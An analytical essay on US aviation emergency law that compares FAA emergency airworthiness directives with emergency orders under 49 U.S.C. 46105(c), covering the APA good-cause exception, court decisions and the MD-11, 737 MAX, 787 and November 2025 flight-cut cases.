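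ABC News' *UPS never required inspection of part that failed before engine flew off* (2026) describes documents showing that Boeing had recommended a more detailed inspection years earlier but never made it compulsory. UPS replied that Boeing had wrongly assured airlines that a failed bearing would not endanger the aircraft. Even after seven reports of flawed bearings, Boeing persuaded the FAA to extend the interval between required inspections from 19,900 flights to 29,260. At hearings in May 2026, officials from Boeing and the FAA admitted they had misunderstood the risk.

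These findings support the decision to ground the MD-11, since the fault was in a part used across the fleet. They also point to a missed opportunity in earlier years, when the FAA could have required the detailed inspection through an ordinary directive, with a proposal and comments, if it had understood what a broken bearing could do. The emergency procedure worked quickly in November 2025, but it could not address a warning that engineers had already classified as minor.

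In an April 2026 letter released by his office, the Louisville congressman Morgan McGarvey called for the MD-11 to be grounded permanently, arguing that the FAA had "clear authority" to do so given the aircraft's structural deficiencies and declining use. The FAA instead approved Boeing's repair method. Airlines had to replace a structural component before flying the aircraft again, and Boeing sent them inspection instructions, as ch-aviation reported.

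FedEx resumed MD-11 cargo flights on 10 May 2026, according to Air Data News, and began returning its 29 MD-11s to service as mechanics finished work on each one. It plans to keep them until 2032. UPS had already decided to retire its own MD-11s. The FAA's statement about the approval mentioned only the MD-11, not the older DC-10 and MD-10.

### Other groundings before the cause was known

On 1 October 2026, an Elixir, a two-seat training aircraft built in France, crashed there during a production flight, killing at least one person. The manufacturer advised all operators to keep their Elixirs on the ground (Le Journal de l'Aviation, *La flotte d’Elixir clouée au sol*, 2026). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which oversees the design, suspended flights on 2 October. On 13 October, the FAA grounded the three Elixirs registered in the United States.

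The eleven-day gap between the two agencies reflects a division of responsibility. Under the FAA's *Airworthiness Directive Process for Mandatory Continuing Airworthiness Information* (2006), a foreign regulator's directive can speed up an American one, but the FAA must still determine for itself that an unsafe condition exists. The delay probably added little risk because only three aircraft were affected and the manufacturer was already advising against flight, but it would matter more for a large fleet.

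The evidence was weaker than for the MD-11, at least in the public account. The Louisville crash had pointed to a particular structure, but *FAA Grounds Elixir Aircraft Following Fatal Accident* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA cited the possible consequences of letting flights continue before the cause was known. That reasoning comes close to treating an unexplained accident as an unsafe condition in itself, and section 39.5 requires more. The agency did find that the condition could exist or develop in other Elixirs, but a court would want to know what supported that finding.

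It is also unclear which of the three routes the FAA used. Ryan calls the rule an emergency directive, while Daleo (2026), in *FAA Grounds Elixir Trainers*, calls it simply an airworthiness directive. The rule appeared in the Federal Register on 13 October, the day Ryan says the FAA issued it, and the comment period ran for 45 days from that date. An emergency directive would normally have gone to the owners before publication, so the rule may have been an immediately adopted one, or the published version of an emergency directive sent a little earlier. The FAA can ground a type by either route, and the owners of the three aircraft might have noticed little difference if the FAA had already telephoned them.

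In an older case, a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a parked Boeing 787 at Boston on 7 January 2013. Nine days later, another 787's battery failed in flight over Japan, forcing an emergency landing, and the FAA issued an emergency directive that day. The directive grounded the six American 787s, all belonging to United Airlines, until the airline modified the battery system or took other action that the FAA approved. Regulators abroad grounded the other 787s.

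The FAA approved Boeing's modifications in April 2013, before investigators had explained why the batteries had short-circuited. Boeing added insulation between the cells and enclosed each battery in a steel box that vented smoke and gas outside the aircraft, so that another battery failure should not endanger the aircraft. A regulator can therefore approve a remedy that makes the consequence of a fault tolerable without removing its cause. This is helpful when nobody fully understands the product, provided that the containment works.

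### How common emergency directives are

The numbers of emergency directives give some indication of how often the FAA issues them. A directive's number consists of the year, the two-week period and a serial number. Serial numbers start at 01 in each period for ordinary directives and are in the fifties for emergency directives. The MD-11 directive was 2025-23-51 and its replacement was 2025-23-53, so the FAA appears to have assigned three emergency numbers in one two-week period, two of them because of the same crash.

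At that rate, the FAA would issue 78 a year, but a fortnight that includes a major accident is a poor basis for an annual estimate. A reliable total would require counting the emergency directives in the FAA's database over several years. Finding out how many ban flight would mean reading each directive, because its number doesn't show what it requires.

Many emergency directives, like the 2018 one on the 737 MAX, require much less than a grounding. One listed by ARSA (2026), the trade association for aircraft repair stations, required the replacement of bearings in a helicopter's main rotor and prohibited installing affected bearings unless they were serviceable.

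Such directives are hard to sort into bans and lesser measures. If mechanics must replace a bearing before the next flight, a helicopter with a spare in the hangar may fly again that afternoon, while one without may be grounded for weeks. The text of the MD-11 directive could also be read as an inspection requirement, but it became a six-month grounding because the FAA did not approve an inspection method until May.

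## Good cause for skipping notice and comment

MD-11 operators spent six months obeying a rule that the FAA had adopted without first asking for comments. The Administrative Procedure Act allows this through two "good cause" exceptions. Each exempts an agency from a different requirement, and an agency may need only one of them.

Section 553 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, *Rule making* (2023), has two good cause exceptions. Under subsection (b)(B), an agency may skip notice and comment if it finds for good cause that they would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". It must include that finding and brief reasons in the rule. Subsection (d)(3) lets an agency waive the 30-day wait between a rule's publication and its effective date, also for good cause, but lists no grounds.

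Comments let the public influence a rule, and the 30-day wait before it takes effect gives people time to prepare. When the FAA restricted air tours in Hawaii in September 1994, it skipped comments but let 30 days pass before the rule took effect, so it needed good cause only under (b)(B). The published MD-11 directive took effect after 17 days, so the FAA needed both exceptions.

Courts also respond differently to the two errors. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025), a court that finds no good cause for skipping comments will often vacate (cancel) the rule. When the only error was putting a rule into effect too early, two appeals courts have suspended it just for the 30 days the agency should have waited. In an emergency, even that suspension may cover the period when the rule is most needed.

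Good cause can also free an agency from duties in other statutes. Normally, a rule with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more must wait 60 days to take effect so that Congress can review it, and agencies must study how their proposals would affect small businesses.

### Actual notice

The FAA relies on 5 U.S.C. 552(a)(1), not good cause, to bind an airline to a directive before the government publishes it. That section protects people from unpublished rules unless they have actual and timely notice of the terms. Anyone who has received the directive has that notice.

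Section 553(b) also mentions actual notice, but of a *proposed* rule. An agency need not publish a proposal if it names the people whom the rule would bind and they have actual notice of the proposal. The engine maker Navistar tried to defend an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule on this basis, because its competitors had talked to the agency while it was gathering information. Judge Brown (2012) replied in *Mack Trucks, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* that actual notice must tell people at least as much as a published proposal would, so that they know what to comment on. An airline that receives a finished directive by email learns what it must do but has had no chance to comment on a proposal, so the FAA still needs good cause.

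### The three grounds

Notice and comment are *impracticable* when they would prevent an agency from doing its job in time. Brown's example is a safety investigation showing that a new rule is needed immediately. They are *unnecessary* when a rule is so routine and minor that neither the industry nor the public would care about it, so this exception is very unlikely to cover a grounding.

On Brown's reading, the *contrary to the public interest* ground requires an agency to show that asking for comments would itself do harm. Showing that skipping them would do no harm isn't enough. The usual example is a rule that people could evade if they had advance notice. During the oil crisis of the 1970s, a court accepted that advance notice of a price freeze could have set off a rush to raise prices. A proposal to halt an open-weight AI model might likewise prompt people to download the weights before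 the halt took effect.

Airworthiness directives fit the "impracticable" ground best, because an aircraft could crash before the comment period ends. Advance notice would do little to help an airline evade a grounding. But the FAA usually claims both impracticability and the public interest. Its good-cause paragraph is mostly standard wording. It cites the "risk to the flying public", briefly describes the danger, and gives the same reasons for shortening the 30-day wait. Claiming both grounds carries little risk for the agency because, as the Congressional Research Service notes, courts rarely distinguish between them.

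### How courts test the claim

Appeals courts agree that the exception is narrow, but they have disagreed about how much to defer to an agency that invokes it. The D.C. Circuit decided in 2014 that it would defer to an agency's reasonable findings of fact but judge for itself whether those facts amount to good cause. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes independently, which probably settles the disagreement in favour of the D.C. Circuit's approach.

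In 1994, the FAA issued a rule for Hawaii air tours without notice and comment. It kept tour aircraft at least 1,500 feet up and required flotation gear on helicopters or on the people in them. In *Hawaii Helicopter Operators Association v. Federal Aviation Administration*, Judge Schroeder (1995) found good cause because the agency had listed 20 air tour accidents since 1991, with 24 deaths. Seven of them happened in 1994, the latest three weeks before the rule. The FAA had also explained why voluntary measures and existing rules were not enough. Schroeder contrasted this with a 1989 case that the FAA lost after forbidding parachuting by letter. In that case, the agency had not explained the emergency, and the only known accident was two years old.

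In *Jifry v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2004), Judge Rogers required much less. In January 2003 the FAA and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) adopted rules that automatically suspend a pilot's certificate when the TSA reports that the pilot is a security threat. Two Saudi pilots objected that the FAA could already suspend any certificate immediately. Rogers agreed, but noted that the FAA did not have to use that power, and that a delay could leave people whom the TSA considered dangerous with valid certificates. The court accepted the agencies' "legitimate concern" about further attacks after 11 September 2001.

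This reasoning does not show urgency very convincingly. The rules came 16 months after the attacks, and the FAA had already revoked both pilots' certificates once, in August 2002, under its existing powers. Congress had since passed a statute requiring such suspensions, which helped the government because vacating the rules would have changed nothing for the pilots. The judges also read classified intelligence reports on the two men, but used them to review the revocations rather than the claim of good cause.

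The agencies that lost had claimed financial emergencies. In *Mack Trucks*, the EPA had announced a limit on nitrogen oxide from heavy diesel engines nine years in advance. Navistar chose a technology that did not meet the limit and kept selling its engines by using old emission credits. When the credits ran low, the EPA adopted an interim rule, without taking comments, that let Navistar sell the engines if it paid a penalty of $1,919 on each. Competitors that had spent heavily to meet the limit sued. Brown found no threat to safety, the environment or national security. The only emergency she found was to Navistar's "bottom line", and the company had brought it on itself. Navistar was still using its credits seven months after it warned the EPA that they would run out.

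Two years later, Judge Brown (2014), in *Sorenson Communications Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, considered a fund that pays for captioned telephone calls. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) feared that Sorenson's giveaways of captioning phones would exhaust the fund, so it restricted the giveaways without asking for comments. Brown called the fund's position a possible cause for concern but "hardly a crisis". The FCC had not shown when the money would run out, whether that would happen before a comment period could end, or why it could not raise or borrow more.

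The FCC might have won if it had calculated when the fund would run out. According to a dissenting commissioner, the fund had spent $70 million of its $128 million in six months and would owe between $108 million and $159 million over the next six. At an even rate of spending, the remaining $58 million would have lasted two or three months. The FCC took seven months to adopt a final rule with comments. With this calculation, the FCC would have answered the court's most important question, but it would still have had to explain why it could not collect more money.

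Whether harm is likely before the comment period ends distinguishes these cases better than whether lives or money are at stake. Courts have occasionally accepted economic emergencies, including one that threatened poultry producers and consumers with shortages. The Ninth Circuit later recorded that the comment period on the Hawaii air tour rule ended on 27 December 1994, three months after the FAA issued the rule. At that year's accident rate, based on the FAA's own figures, waiting until then would have meant about two more accidents.

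An agency can also undermine its claim of good cause by waiting too long. The Congressional Research Service cites decisions rejecting such claims after delays of six to eight months, although the Supreme Court allowed two months for preparing an emergency rule on COVID-19. The MD-11 directive would do well on this test, since the FAA issued it four days after the crash. But if there had been no second 737 MAX crash, and the FAA had decided in June 2019 that its December 2018 risk analysis justified a grounding, an airline could have argued that six months of inaction disproved the emergency, even though the aircraft was just as dangerous as before. The FAA would have needed new evidence or a good explanation of why it had misread the earlier analysis.

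### A threat with no clear end

The timing of harm is harder to predict when the danger is general. A danger from an AI model might resemble the threat of cyberattack, which can last for years without being tied to a particular accident or date.

The TSA proposed cybersecurity requirements for large airports in August 2022, received hundreds of comments from the industry and others, and withdrew the proposal in November for further discussion. On 7 March 2023 it imposed much the same requirements on an emergency basis. Airports had 30 days to list their critical computer systems and 90 days to submit a plan for protecting them. TSA (2023) announced that the measure followed "extensive collaboration" with the industry, which is hard to reconcile with treating it as too urgent for public comment.

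Spokane's airport board challenged the measure and lost. Judge Rao explained in *Spokane Airport Board v. Transportation Security Administration* (2026) that the TSA had relied on its own regulation, 49 CFR 1542.105(d), which lets it amend airports' security programmes without public comment in an emergency that requires immediate action. Spokane argued that the TSA could skip comments only under a statute, 49 U.S.C. 114(l)(2). Emergency measures under that statute lapse after 90 days unless the Transportation Security Oversight Board, a group of senior federal officials, ratifies them. According to DHS's *Recommendation Regarding Emergency Action in Aviation* (2024), the Board had advised on 20 April 2023 that a cybersecurity emergency existed, but Spokane complained that the Board had never ratified the amendment.

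The court refused to consider this argument because nobody had raised it with the TSA first. It held that the agency had authority over cybersecurity and had acted reasonably, but it didn't decide whether the threat was good cause under the Administrative Procedure Act. The same rule, in section 46110(d), applies to challenges to FAA orders, but it excuses anyone with a reasonable ground for not objecting earlier. Somebody bound by an emergency directive might well have one.

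Spokane might have done better to argue that an agency cannot use its own regulation to escape the Administrative Procedure Act. The same court had held this five months earlier in *City of Billings v. Transportation Security Administration*, in an opinion by Judge Srinivasan (2025). That case concerned a requirement that airports screen their workers, which the TSA had adopted after consulting only airport operators. The agency relied on another paragraph of the same regulation and did not claim good cause. The court vacated the requirement but, because of the security risk, left it in force while the TSA prepared a replacement. The TSA could have answered Spokane that its emergency finding amounted to a finding of good cause, since paragraph (d) borrows the phrase "contrary to the public interest". The court would then have had to decide whether a lasting threat is enough for good cause.

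A court in Chicago has decided whether an agency can keep renewing emergency measures, but under the TSA's own statute. Since October 2022 the TSA had issued emergency cybersecurity directives to railroads, renewing them each year. The railroad trade associations ASLRRA and AAR (2024) argued that the TSA should use its emergency power only for a distinct event and a limited time. Judge Kirsch (2025), in *Grand Trunk Corporation v. TSA*, disagreed, reasoning that the statute requires only that the TSA determine that it must act immediately to protect transportation security, and that American presidents have kept some national emergencies going for decades. Kirsch added that emergency directives are probably the wrong way to set up permanent programmes. By then the TSA had proposed an ordinary rule.

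That decision would not help an agency much with good cause, which courts judge more strictly. When a threat has already lasted for years, an agency usually has time to collect comments, and the TSA let seven months pass between its airport proposal and its emergency amendment. *Jifry* shows that judges may be lenient about terrorism, but a claim based only on general danger would probably fail. One based on new intelligence about a specific weakness would have a much better chance. Congress can also exempt an agency from showing good cause, as it did for the TSA's emergency directives and the FAA's emergency orders.

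### Whether later comments and review are enough

The good cause exception may begin to look like a formality if the FAA puts much the same paragraph in every urgent directive. The exception is common across the government. Government Accountability Office figures cited by the Congressional Research Service imply that agencies claimed good cause for about 27% of their rules between 2003 and 2010, though they often claimed other exceptions as well.

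Standard wording is not a serious fault in itself, because courts do not require a particular formula and a directive describes the unsafe condition elsewhere in its text. The main weakness is that the FAA may call a danger urgent without saying how much harm a comment period would risk. For airliners, it could often estimate this with the method it uses to decide how long to allow for a repair, but a reliable estimate would have been hard to make so soon after the MD-11 crash.

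Defenders of the exception can reply that the public may comment afterwards and that courts can intervene, as Schroeder noted in upholding the Hawaiian rule. But agencies did not respond to comments on about a third of the major interim rules they issued from 2003 to 2010. Another analysis found that agencies never replaced 69% of interim rules under President Obama and 82% in President Trump's first term. These figures suggest that a promise to reconsider a rule offers little protection without a deadline, although they cover all agencies and the FAA does follow some emergency directives with a second rule.

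Judicial review is slow. The court in *Mack Trucks* hurried but still decided the case more than four months after the date of the rule, and Spokane waited almost three years. An agency can also avoid a ruling on good cause by taking comments later. In July 2025 the EPA postponed several pollution deadlines for steel mills without first asking for comments, and in December it confirmed the new deadlines after considering comments. Judge Rao (2026), in *Clean Air Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, dismissed the complaint about the missing comments as moot because cancelling the interim rule would no longer have helped anyone.

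Sorenson avoided this result because it had lost payments under the interim rule and could recover them if the court vacated the rule. An airline facing a fine for breaking an emergency directive would have a similar interest in a ruling. An airline that had obeyed the directive and lost revenue would not get its money back, but it might still persuade a court to hear the case, as the foreign airlines did after the DC-10 ban.

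On 9 April 2025 President Trump directed agencies to use the good cause exception when repealing regulations they consider unlawful. His memorandum does not lower the standard for a safety directive, and a president cannot change the statute by memorandum. At least one court has held that the public should be able to comment on whether a regulation is unlawful.

A bill introduced in the 2023–24 Congress would instead have made interim emergency rules expire after 180 days unless the agency had begun the ordinary process for replacing them. The MD-11 stayed grounded for about that long. Under the bill, the FAA could still have acted within days of the crash.

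## Emergency orders under section 46105(c) and how they differ from directives

Section 46105(c) of the U.S. Code gives the FAA Administrator the power to issue emergency orders. An airline that objects to an emergency directive can argue that the FAA lacked good cause for skipping public comment, but it cannot make that argument against an emergency order. The subsection requires the agency only to begin a proceeding about the emergency.

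### The wording of the power

To issue an emergency order, the Administrator must be "of the opinion that an emergency exists" in air safety and that it requires immediate action. A court therefore considers whether the Administrator had a rational basis for that opinion, and does not have to agree with it. The section does not define "emergency" or mention aircraft design, so the danger could come from a reckless pilot or a shortage of air traffic controllers as well as from a faulty part.

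Under section 46105(c), the Administrator may act on a complaint or unprompted, and may "prescribe regulations and issue orders". Because the section covers both, the distinction between rules and orders matters much less than it otherwise would. The 2019 order against the 737 MAX looks more like a rule under the Administrative Procedure Act, because it applied to every operator in the country from then on, but the label made no difference since the FAA could have issued either. Presumably the FAA could even adopt an airworthiness directive under section 46105(c) without finding good cause, although it does not usually do so.

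The FAA may act "with or without notice", so an airline may first hear of an order when it is already in force. The Administrator may also act "without regard to this part" and to subchapter II of chapter 5 of title 5. "This part" is part A of the aviation subtitle, which contains most of the law on air safety, from type certificates to civil penalties. Subchapter II contains the APA's requirements for making rules and orders, including notice and comment, the 30-day wait before a rule takes effect, and formal hearings. The APA's provisions on judicial review are in chapter 7, so they still apply.

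When the FAA issues an emergency order, it "shall begin a proceeding immediately" about the emergency and give it preference when practicable. Congress did not specify the kind of proceeding or a deadline for finishing it, and the order does not lapse if the FAA neglects this duty. An FAA order remains in force under its own terms or until it is superseded, so one without an end date can outlast the emergency unless the FAA or a court intervenes.

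### Whether an emergency order must state its findings

Section 46105(b) requires the FAA to include in an order the findings of fact that support it, and to serve the order on the people affected. Subsection (c) allows the FAA to issue emergency orders "without regard to this part", and subsection (b) is in that part. Read literally, subsection (c) therefore removes both duties in an emergency, and the FAA could order an airline to stop flying without stating any findings.

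The section's history, however, suggests that emergency orders must still include findings. The emergency power comes from the Federal Aviation Act of 1958, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 85-726* (1958), which let the Administrator act "with or without notice, hearing, or the making or filing of a report". The Act did not list findings among the things the Administrator could skip, and another subsection required "every order" to set them out. Congress replaced the list with the words "without regard to this part" in 1994, when it reorganized the transport statutes. According to the revisers' notes, the change was made to eliminate unnecessary words. The same bill, U.S. Congress' *H. R. 1758*, provided that the new text "may not be construed as making a substantive change".

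A "report" in the 1958 Act may have included written findings, as the FAA could argue, but the Act used the words "findings of fact" elsewhere in the same section, so Congress could easily have used them here. The literal reading is also too broad, because the right to petition a court against an FAA order is in the same part of the statute, and an exemption from the whole part would abolish it. Courts do hear such petitions, and the FAA explained in the 737 MAX order how to file one.

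The FAA has also relied on the 1994 bill's promise not to change the law. In November 2025, it described its power over airspace with a phrase from the 1958 Act that the revisers had dropped as surplus, and said in a footnote that they had intended no change. It could hardly object if an airline made the same argument about the duty to state findings. That duty therefore probably survives, though it rarely matters in practice because an order without findings would be very hard to defend in court.

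The 1994 revisers dropped two other phrases from the emergency power as surplus. The 1958 Act had allowed only orders that were "just and reasonable" and "essential in the interest of safety". If the revision changed nothing of substance, these limits survive as well. They could be more useful to an airline than the duty to state findings, because the airline could accept that there was an emergency and argue that a narrower order would have been enough.

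### Review in the courts of appeals

Challenges to emergency orders go to the courts of appeals under section 46110 (U.S. Code, *Judicial review*). The petition is due within 60 days, as for other FAA orders, and the court accepts a later one only if there were reasonable grounds for the delay. The court's jurisdiction is exclusive, so trial courts cannot hear the challenge, and only the Supreme Court can review its decision. The court can also order the FAA to conduct further proceedings, so an airline can use a petition to enforce the FAA's duty to begin a proceeding.

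The court can pause the order for good cause after giving the FAA reasonable notice. The 1958 Act required at least five days' notice, so a court could not pause a grounding until those days had passed.

The 60-day limit is badly suited to a long emergency. An airline might accept a grounding in March and conclude in December that the emergency has passed, by which time it can no longer challenge the original order. It would probably have to ask the FAA to lift the order and then petition against the refusal. The 1958 Act expressly allowed review of any order, "affirmative or negative", and the revisers removed those words, too, only because they considered them surplus.

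Courts review the FAA's finding of an emergency leniently. In *Don R. Ickes v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2002), the Third Circuit asked only whether the finding was a "clear error of judgment" with no rational basis in fact. The Ninth Circuit applied much the same test to an emergency action against a pilot's certificate in *Robert Tur v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1993). In a 2021 case, the D.C. Circuit looked for substantial evidence of an emergency. Under any of these tests, courts are less strict with the FAA than when it invokes the good cause exception.

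The Third Circuit has rejected an argument similar to another possible objection, that "emergency" is too vague a word to support such a drastic power. It ruled in 1975, after the FAA revoked the certificate of Air East, an air taxi company whose aircraft had crashed and killed 12 people. According to *Certificates-Emergency Revocation*, a law journal's note on the case, the court found that the emergency revocation power was not unconstitutionally vague and did not violate due process.

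Certificate holders can also ask the NTSB to review the finding of an emergency, and have two days to do so, according to the NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals*. This review is not available for an emergency order that does not affect a certificate, so an airline with grounded MAXs in 2019 would have had to go straight to a federal court.

### The 737 MAX order of 13 March 2019

Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's Acting Administrator, signed the order *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019) three days after the Ethiopian Airlines crash. Two of its three numbered findings describe that crash and the Lion Air crash of October 2018. The third is that the two models in the MAX series share "nearly identical design features".

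The FAA acted that day because investigators had obtained new information from the Ethiopian wreckage about the aircraft's configuration just after take-off, and satellite tracking had given them a better picture of its flight path. Together, the two sources showed "some similarities" to the Lion Air crash. Elwell concluded that the FAA should investigate "the possibility of a shared cause", and grounded the MAX in the meantime.

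This falls well short of finding a defect. Elwell did not mention the flight-control software MCAS, an unsafe condition or any estimate of risk, although the FAA had found an unsafe condition in the MAX the previous November and in December had predicted more crashes. But the order would very likely have survived a challenge, because two nearly new aircraft of the same model had crashed soon after take-off within five months of each other, which is a rational basis for suspecting a common fault.

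The order covered US airlines flying the MAX anywhere in the world and anyone flying it in US territory. It took effect immediately, when some aircraft would have been in the air. The FAA let these continue to their "soonest planned landing" but not take off again. The word "planned" suggests that pilots could continue to their destination instead of diverting to the nearest airport. The FAA could also permit flights without passengers for storage, repairs or testing, and could issue experimental certificates so that Boeing could try out design changes.

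A small business or private individual who broke the order faced a civil penalty of up to $13,333 for each flight. A pilot faced up to $1,466 per flight or the loss of a licence. The FAA gave no figure for large airlines in the order, but warned that it could revoke an airline's certificate, which for most airlines would have been a much greater threat than a fine.

#### How the order ended

The order had no end date, and the MAX stayed grounded for 20 months. Elwell had written that the FAA "intends to initiate a proceeding, as appropriate", which is weaker than the statute's "shall begin a proceeding immediately". The FAA proposed a corrective airworthiness directive on 6 August 2020, almost 17 months after the grounding. If that proposal began the required proceeding, the FAA did not begin it immediately. The FAA could answer that it had been working on the problem all along and could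 not propose a fix before Boeing finished designing it. That answer is fair on the facts, but it leaves the duty to begin immediately with little practical force.

FAA Administrator Steve Dickson rescinded the order on 18 November 2020. The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020) ended the order at different times for different aircraft, because no single legal instrument could replace it.

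| Aircraft | When the order ended | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft that the FAA certified from then on | Immediately | The amended type design, which the FAA had approved the day before |
| Foreign-registered aircraft in US airspace | Immediately | The home country's requirements, with the FAA able to restrict access under an international treaty if they fell short |
| Existing American-registered aircraft | When the Federal Register published AD 2020-24-02 | That directive, which required corrective action before further flight |

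The later date for the existing American fleet prevented a gap between the order and the directive. If the order had ended for these aircraft on 18 November, an airline could in principle have flown an unmodified MAX until the Federal Register published the directive. The FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022) shows how the first and third groups were related, since the directive covered aircraft that had received their certificates before the date of the rescission.

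After the FAA ended the order, airlines still had to modify each existing American MAX, carry out maintenance and retrain their pilots before the aircraft could fly again. The FAA had replaced a ban on the whole type with a condition that each owner could meet separately.

### When rule-breaking is an emergency

Don Ickes flew a Challenger II aircraft from a field on his property in Osterburg, Pennsylvania. He maintained that it was an ultralight, which needs neither registration nor an airworthiness certificate. But an ultralight may carry only one person and must weigh less than 254 pounds. Ickes's aircraft had two seats and weighed 300 pounds. An exemption for training flights had expired in June 2000.

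The FAA had fined Ickes $3,000 in 1992, revoked his student pilot certificate in 1999 for flying dangerously, and fined him $28,000 in January 2001. Neighbours then reported that he was still flying. In June the FAA found an internet advertisement inviting the public to a weekend at "Ickes Recreational Park", with flying demonstrations and a "candy drop for children". On 28 June, the day before the event, the FAA ordered him to stop flying the Challenger or any other aircraft until he had the necessary certificates and an inspection.

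Ickes argued that the FAA's complaints had little to do with safety and had built up over a year or two. That objection is good in principle, and AviationPros' *FAA Emergency Action Revisited* raises much the same one about emergency action against certificates, calling it "nonsense" to claim an emergency when the FAA has had the facts for six months to a year. An agency that waits that long can lose a claim of good cause.

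The Third Circuit upheld the order because the FAA now knew the dates on which Ickes planned to fly an uninspected aircraft at the air show, in front of a crowd and close to a low-level airway and two airports with commercial traffic, and had little time to stop him. This reasoning is convincing for the weekend of the show but less so for the rest of the order, which had no end date and covered every aircraft Ickes might fly. After that weekend, the FAA could have used its ordinary procedure for a cease-and-desist order, which requires advance notice.

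*Warbird Adventures* extends the meaning of "emergency" further. Thom Richard's company in Kissimmee, Florida, gave paid flying lessons in old military aircraft, including a Curtiss-Wright P-40N. The FAA had certified the P-40N in the "limited" category, which bars carrying people for payment without an exemption. Richard argued that the rule didn't apply to flying lessons. The FAA issued its order in July 2020, according to *DC Court of Appeals Upholds FAA Emergency Cease and Desist Order* (2021), a summary by the law firm Eckert Seamans.

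In *Warbird Adventures, Inc. and Thom Richard v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2021), the D.C. Circuit found enough evidence of an emergency for three reasons. The company had kept giving the lessons after FAA inspectors said they were illegal, had kept advertising them after the agency's lawyers sent a letter and an administrative action began, and would not promise to stop. The judges conceded that perhaps none of these reasons would have been enough alone.

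All three reasons show that Warbird was likely to keep breaking the rule, but not that anyone was in immediate danger. The court cited no accident, mechanical fault or upcoming event like Ickes's air show. It may have assumed that carrying paying students in an aircraft without the right certification is dangerous in itself, but on that view almost any persistent breach of a certification rule could count as an emergency. The decision was brief and unpublished, so it is weak authority for that broad principle. Still, it suggests that the FAA can use section 46105(c) against someone who openly refuses to comply, even if the danger is no greater than it was a year earlier.

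### The flight cuts of November 2025

The FAA used the power on a much larger scale during the government shutdown of 2025. Air traffic controllers had been working without pay since 3 October. The American Association of Airport Executives' *FAA Issues Emergency Order Restricting Air Carrier Operations at 40 Airports* (2025) reports that the FAA issued its order on the evening of 6 November. By 6 a.m. the next day, airlines had to cut their scheduled domestic flights at 40 busy airports by 4%. The cuts were to reach 10% a week later. A large airline faced a penalty of up to $75,000 for every flight above its limit.

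The FAA's *Emergency Order Establishing Operating Limitations on the Use of Navigable Airspace* (2025) cites three statutory powers. Section 40103 lets the agency control the use of airspace for safety and efficiency, section 40113 is its general power to issue orders, and section 46105(c) is its emergency power. The FAA probably needed all three. Section 40103 is the most natural authority for limiting the number of flights, and section 46105(c) allowed the FAA to impose the limit overnight. The order therefore doesn't clearly show how much the emergency power can support alone, particularly as the FAA was concerned about delays as well as safety.

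The FAA based its safety case on voluntary reports from October and other data that suggested stress at the 40 airports. It argued that staff shortages were causing fatigue and increasing the danger, but it gave no figures and acknowledged that existing measures "have managed risk". A court applying the lenient test would probably have accepted this, because a regulator does not have to wait for a collision before deciding that its controllers are too tired. However, the FAA never declared in the order, in the words of the statute, that an emergency existed and required immediate action, and a careful challenger would have raised that omission.

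No aircraft was at fault, and the order covered more than airlines. It limited commercial space launches and re-entries to the hours between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. and let controllers withdraw some services from small aircraft. The FAA also wanted airlines to spread the cuts evenly, which might require competitors to discuss their schedules, so it consulted the Justice Department. The department replied that it was not inclined to bring antitrust cases over steps taken to comply with the order.

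Staffing improved before the cuts reached 10%. The FAA held them at 6% in a replacement order on 12 November, and its *November 14 Addendum* (2025) reduced them to 3%. The FAA's *Cancellation of Emergency Order* (2025) ended the restrictions from 17 November, ten days after they began, but preserved the agency's right to penalize airlines that had broken them. Unlike a directive, which spells out technical work on an aircraft, the order set a single percentage that the FAA could change as new data arrived.

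### Why the FAA chooses an order or a directive

The two instruments can have the same immediate effect on an airline, but the FAA has to establish different things to use them.

| | Emergency order | Emergency directive |
|---|---|---|
| What the FAA must find | An emergency in air safety | An unsafe condition in a product, likely to exist or develop in others of the same type design |
| Whom it can cover | Anyone flying in US territory, and American airlines abroad | Operators of the product |
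| Remedy | None required | Usually an inspection, a repair or a limit on use |
| Public comment | The statute exempts the order | The FAA must show good cause for skipping it |
| What the FAA must do next | Begin a proceeding immediately | Publish the directive within 30 days and invite comments |
| How an aircraft flies again | The FAA rescinds or changes the order, or permits the flight | The owner carries out the required work |

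The FAA grounded the MAX by order in 2019 but used emergency directives for the Boeing 787 in 2013 and the MD-11 in 2025. It also used one in January 2024, after a panel filling an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9. Elwell did not explain why he chose an order over a directive, so any explanation has to be inferred from the circumstances.

Speed is not a good explanation for why the FAA grounded the MAX with an emergency order rather than a directive. The FAA issued the 787 directive on the day of the second battery failure and the MAX 9 directive the day after the panel blew out, but it issued the MAX order three days after the Ethiopian crash.

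The order's wider reach is a better reason to use it instead of a directive. In 1979, the FAA needed a separate regulation to keep foreign-registered DC-10s out of American airspace, while in 2019 a single emergency order covered both American and foreign aircraft. But China and the European Union had already grounded the 737 MAX by then, so far fewer foreign flights were left to stop.

The evidence probably mattered most. The failures in 2013, 2024 and 2025 pointed to the battery, the door panel and the engine pylon respectively, so the FAA could describe the danger and tell operators what to inspect or modify, even if it had not yet approved a method. On 13 March 2019, it had two similar flight paths and some information from the wreckage, which was enough to show that there was an emergency but not yet what was wrong with the aircraft.

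The FAA could still have used a directive. It had already found in November 2018 that a faulty sensor could force the MAX's nose down, and it could have prohibited flight until operators corrected this by an approved method. To justify that on the basis of the Ethiopian crash, it would have had to conclude that the same fault was probably responsible and that its earlier instructions to pilots were not enough. An order let the agency ground the aircraft without reaching either conclusion.

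The way the order ended fits this explanation. Once the FAA had identified the common cause and approved a fix, it moved the existing American fleet to a directive, which specified the work each owner had to do and also applied to later buyers. Airlines and mechanics already had routines for complying with directives, so the FAA did not need to create a new system to check 737s one by one.

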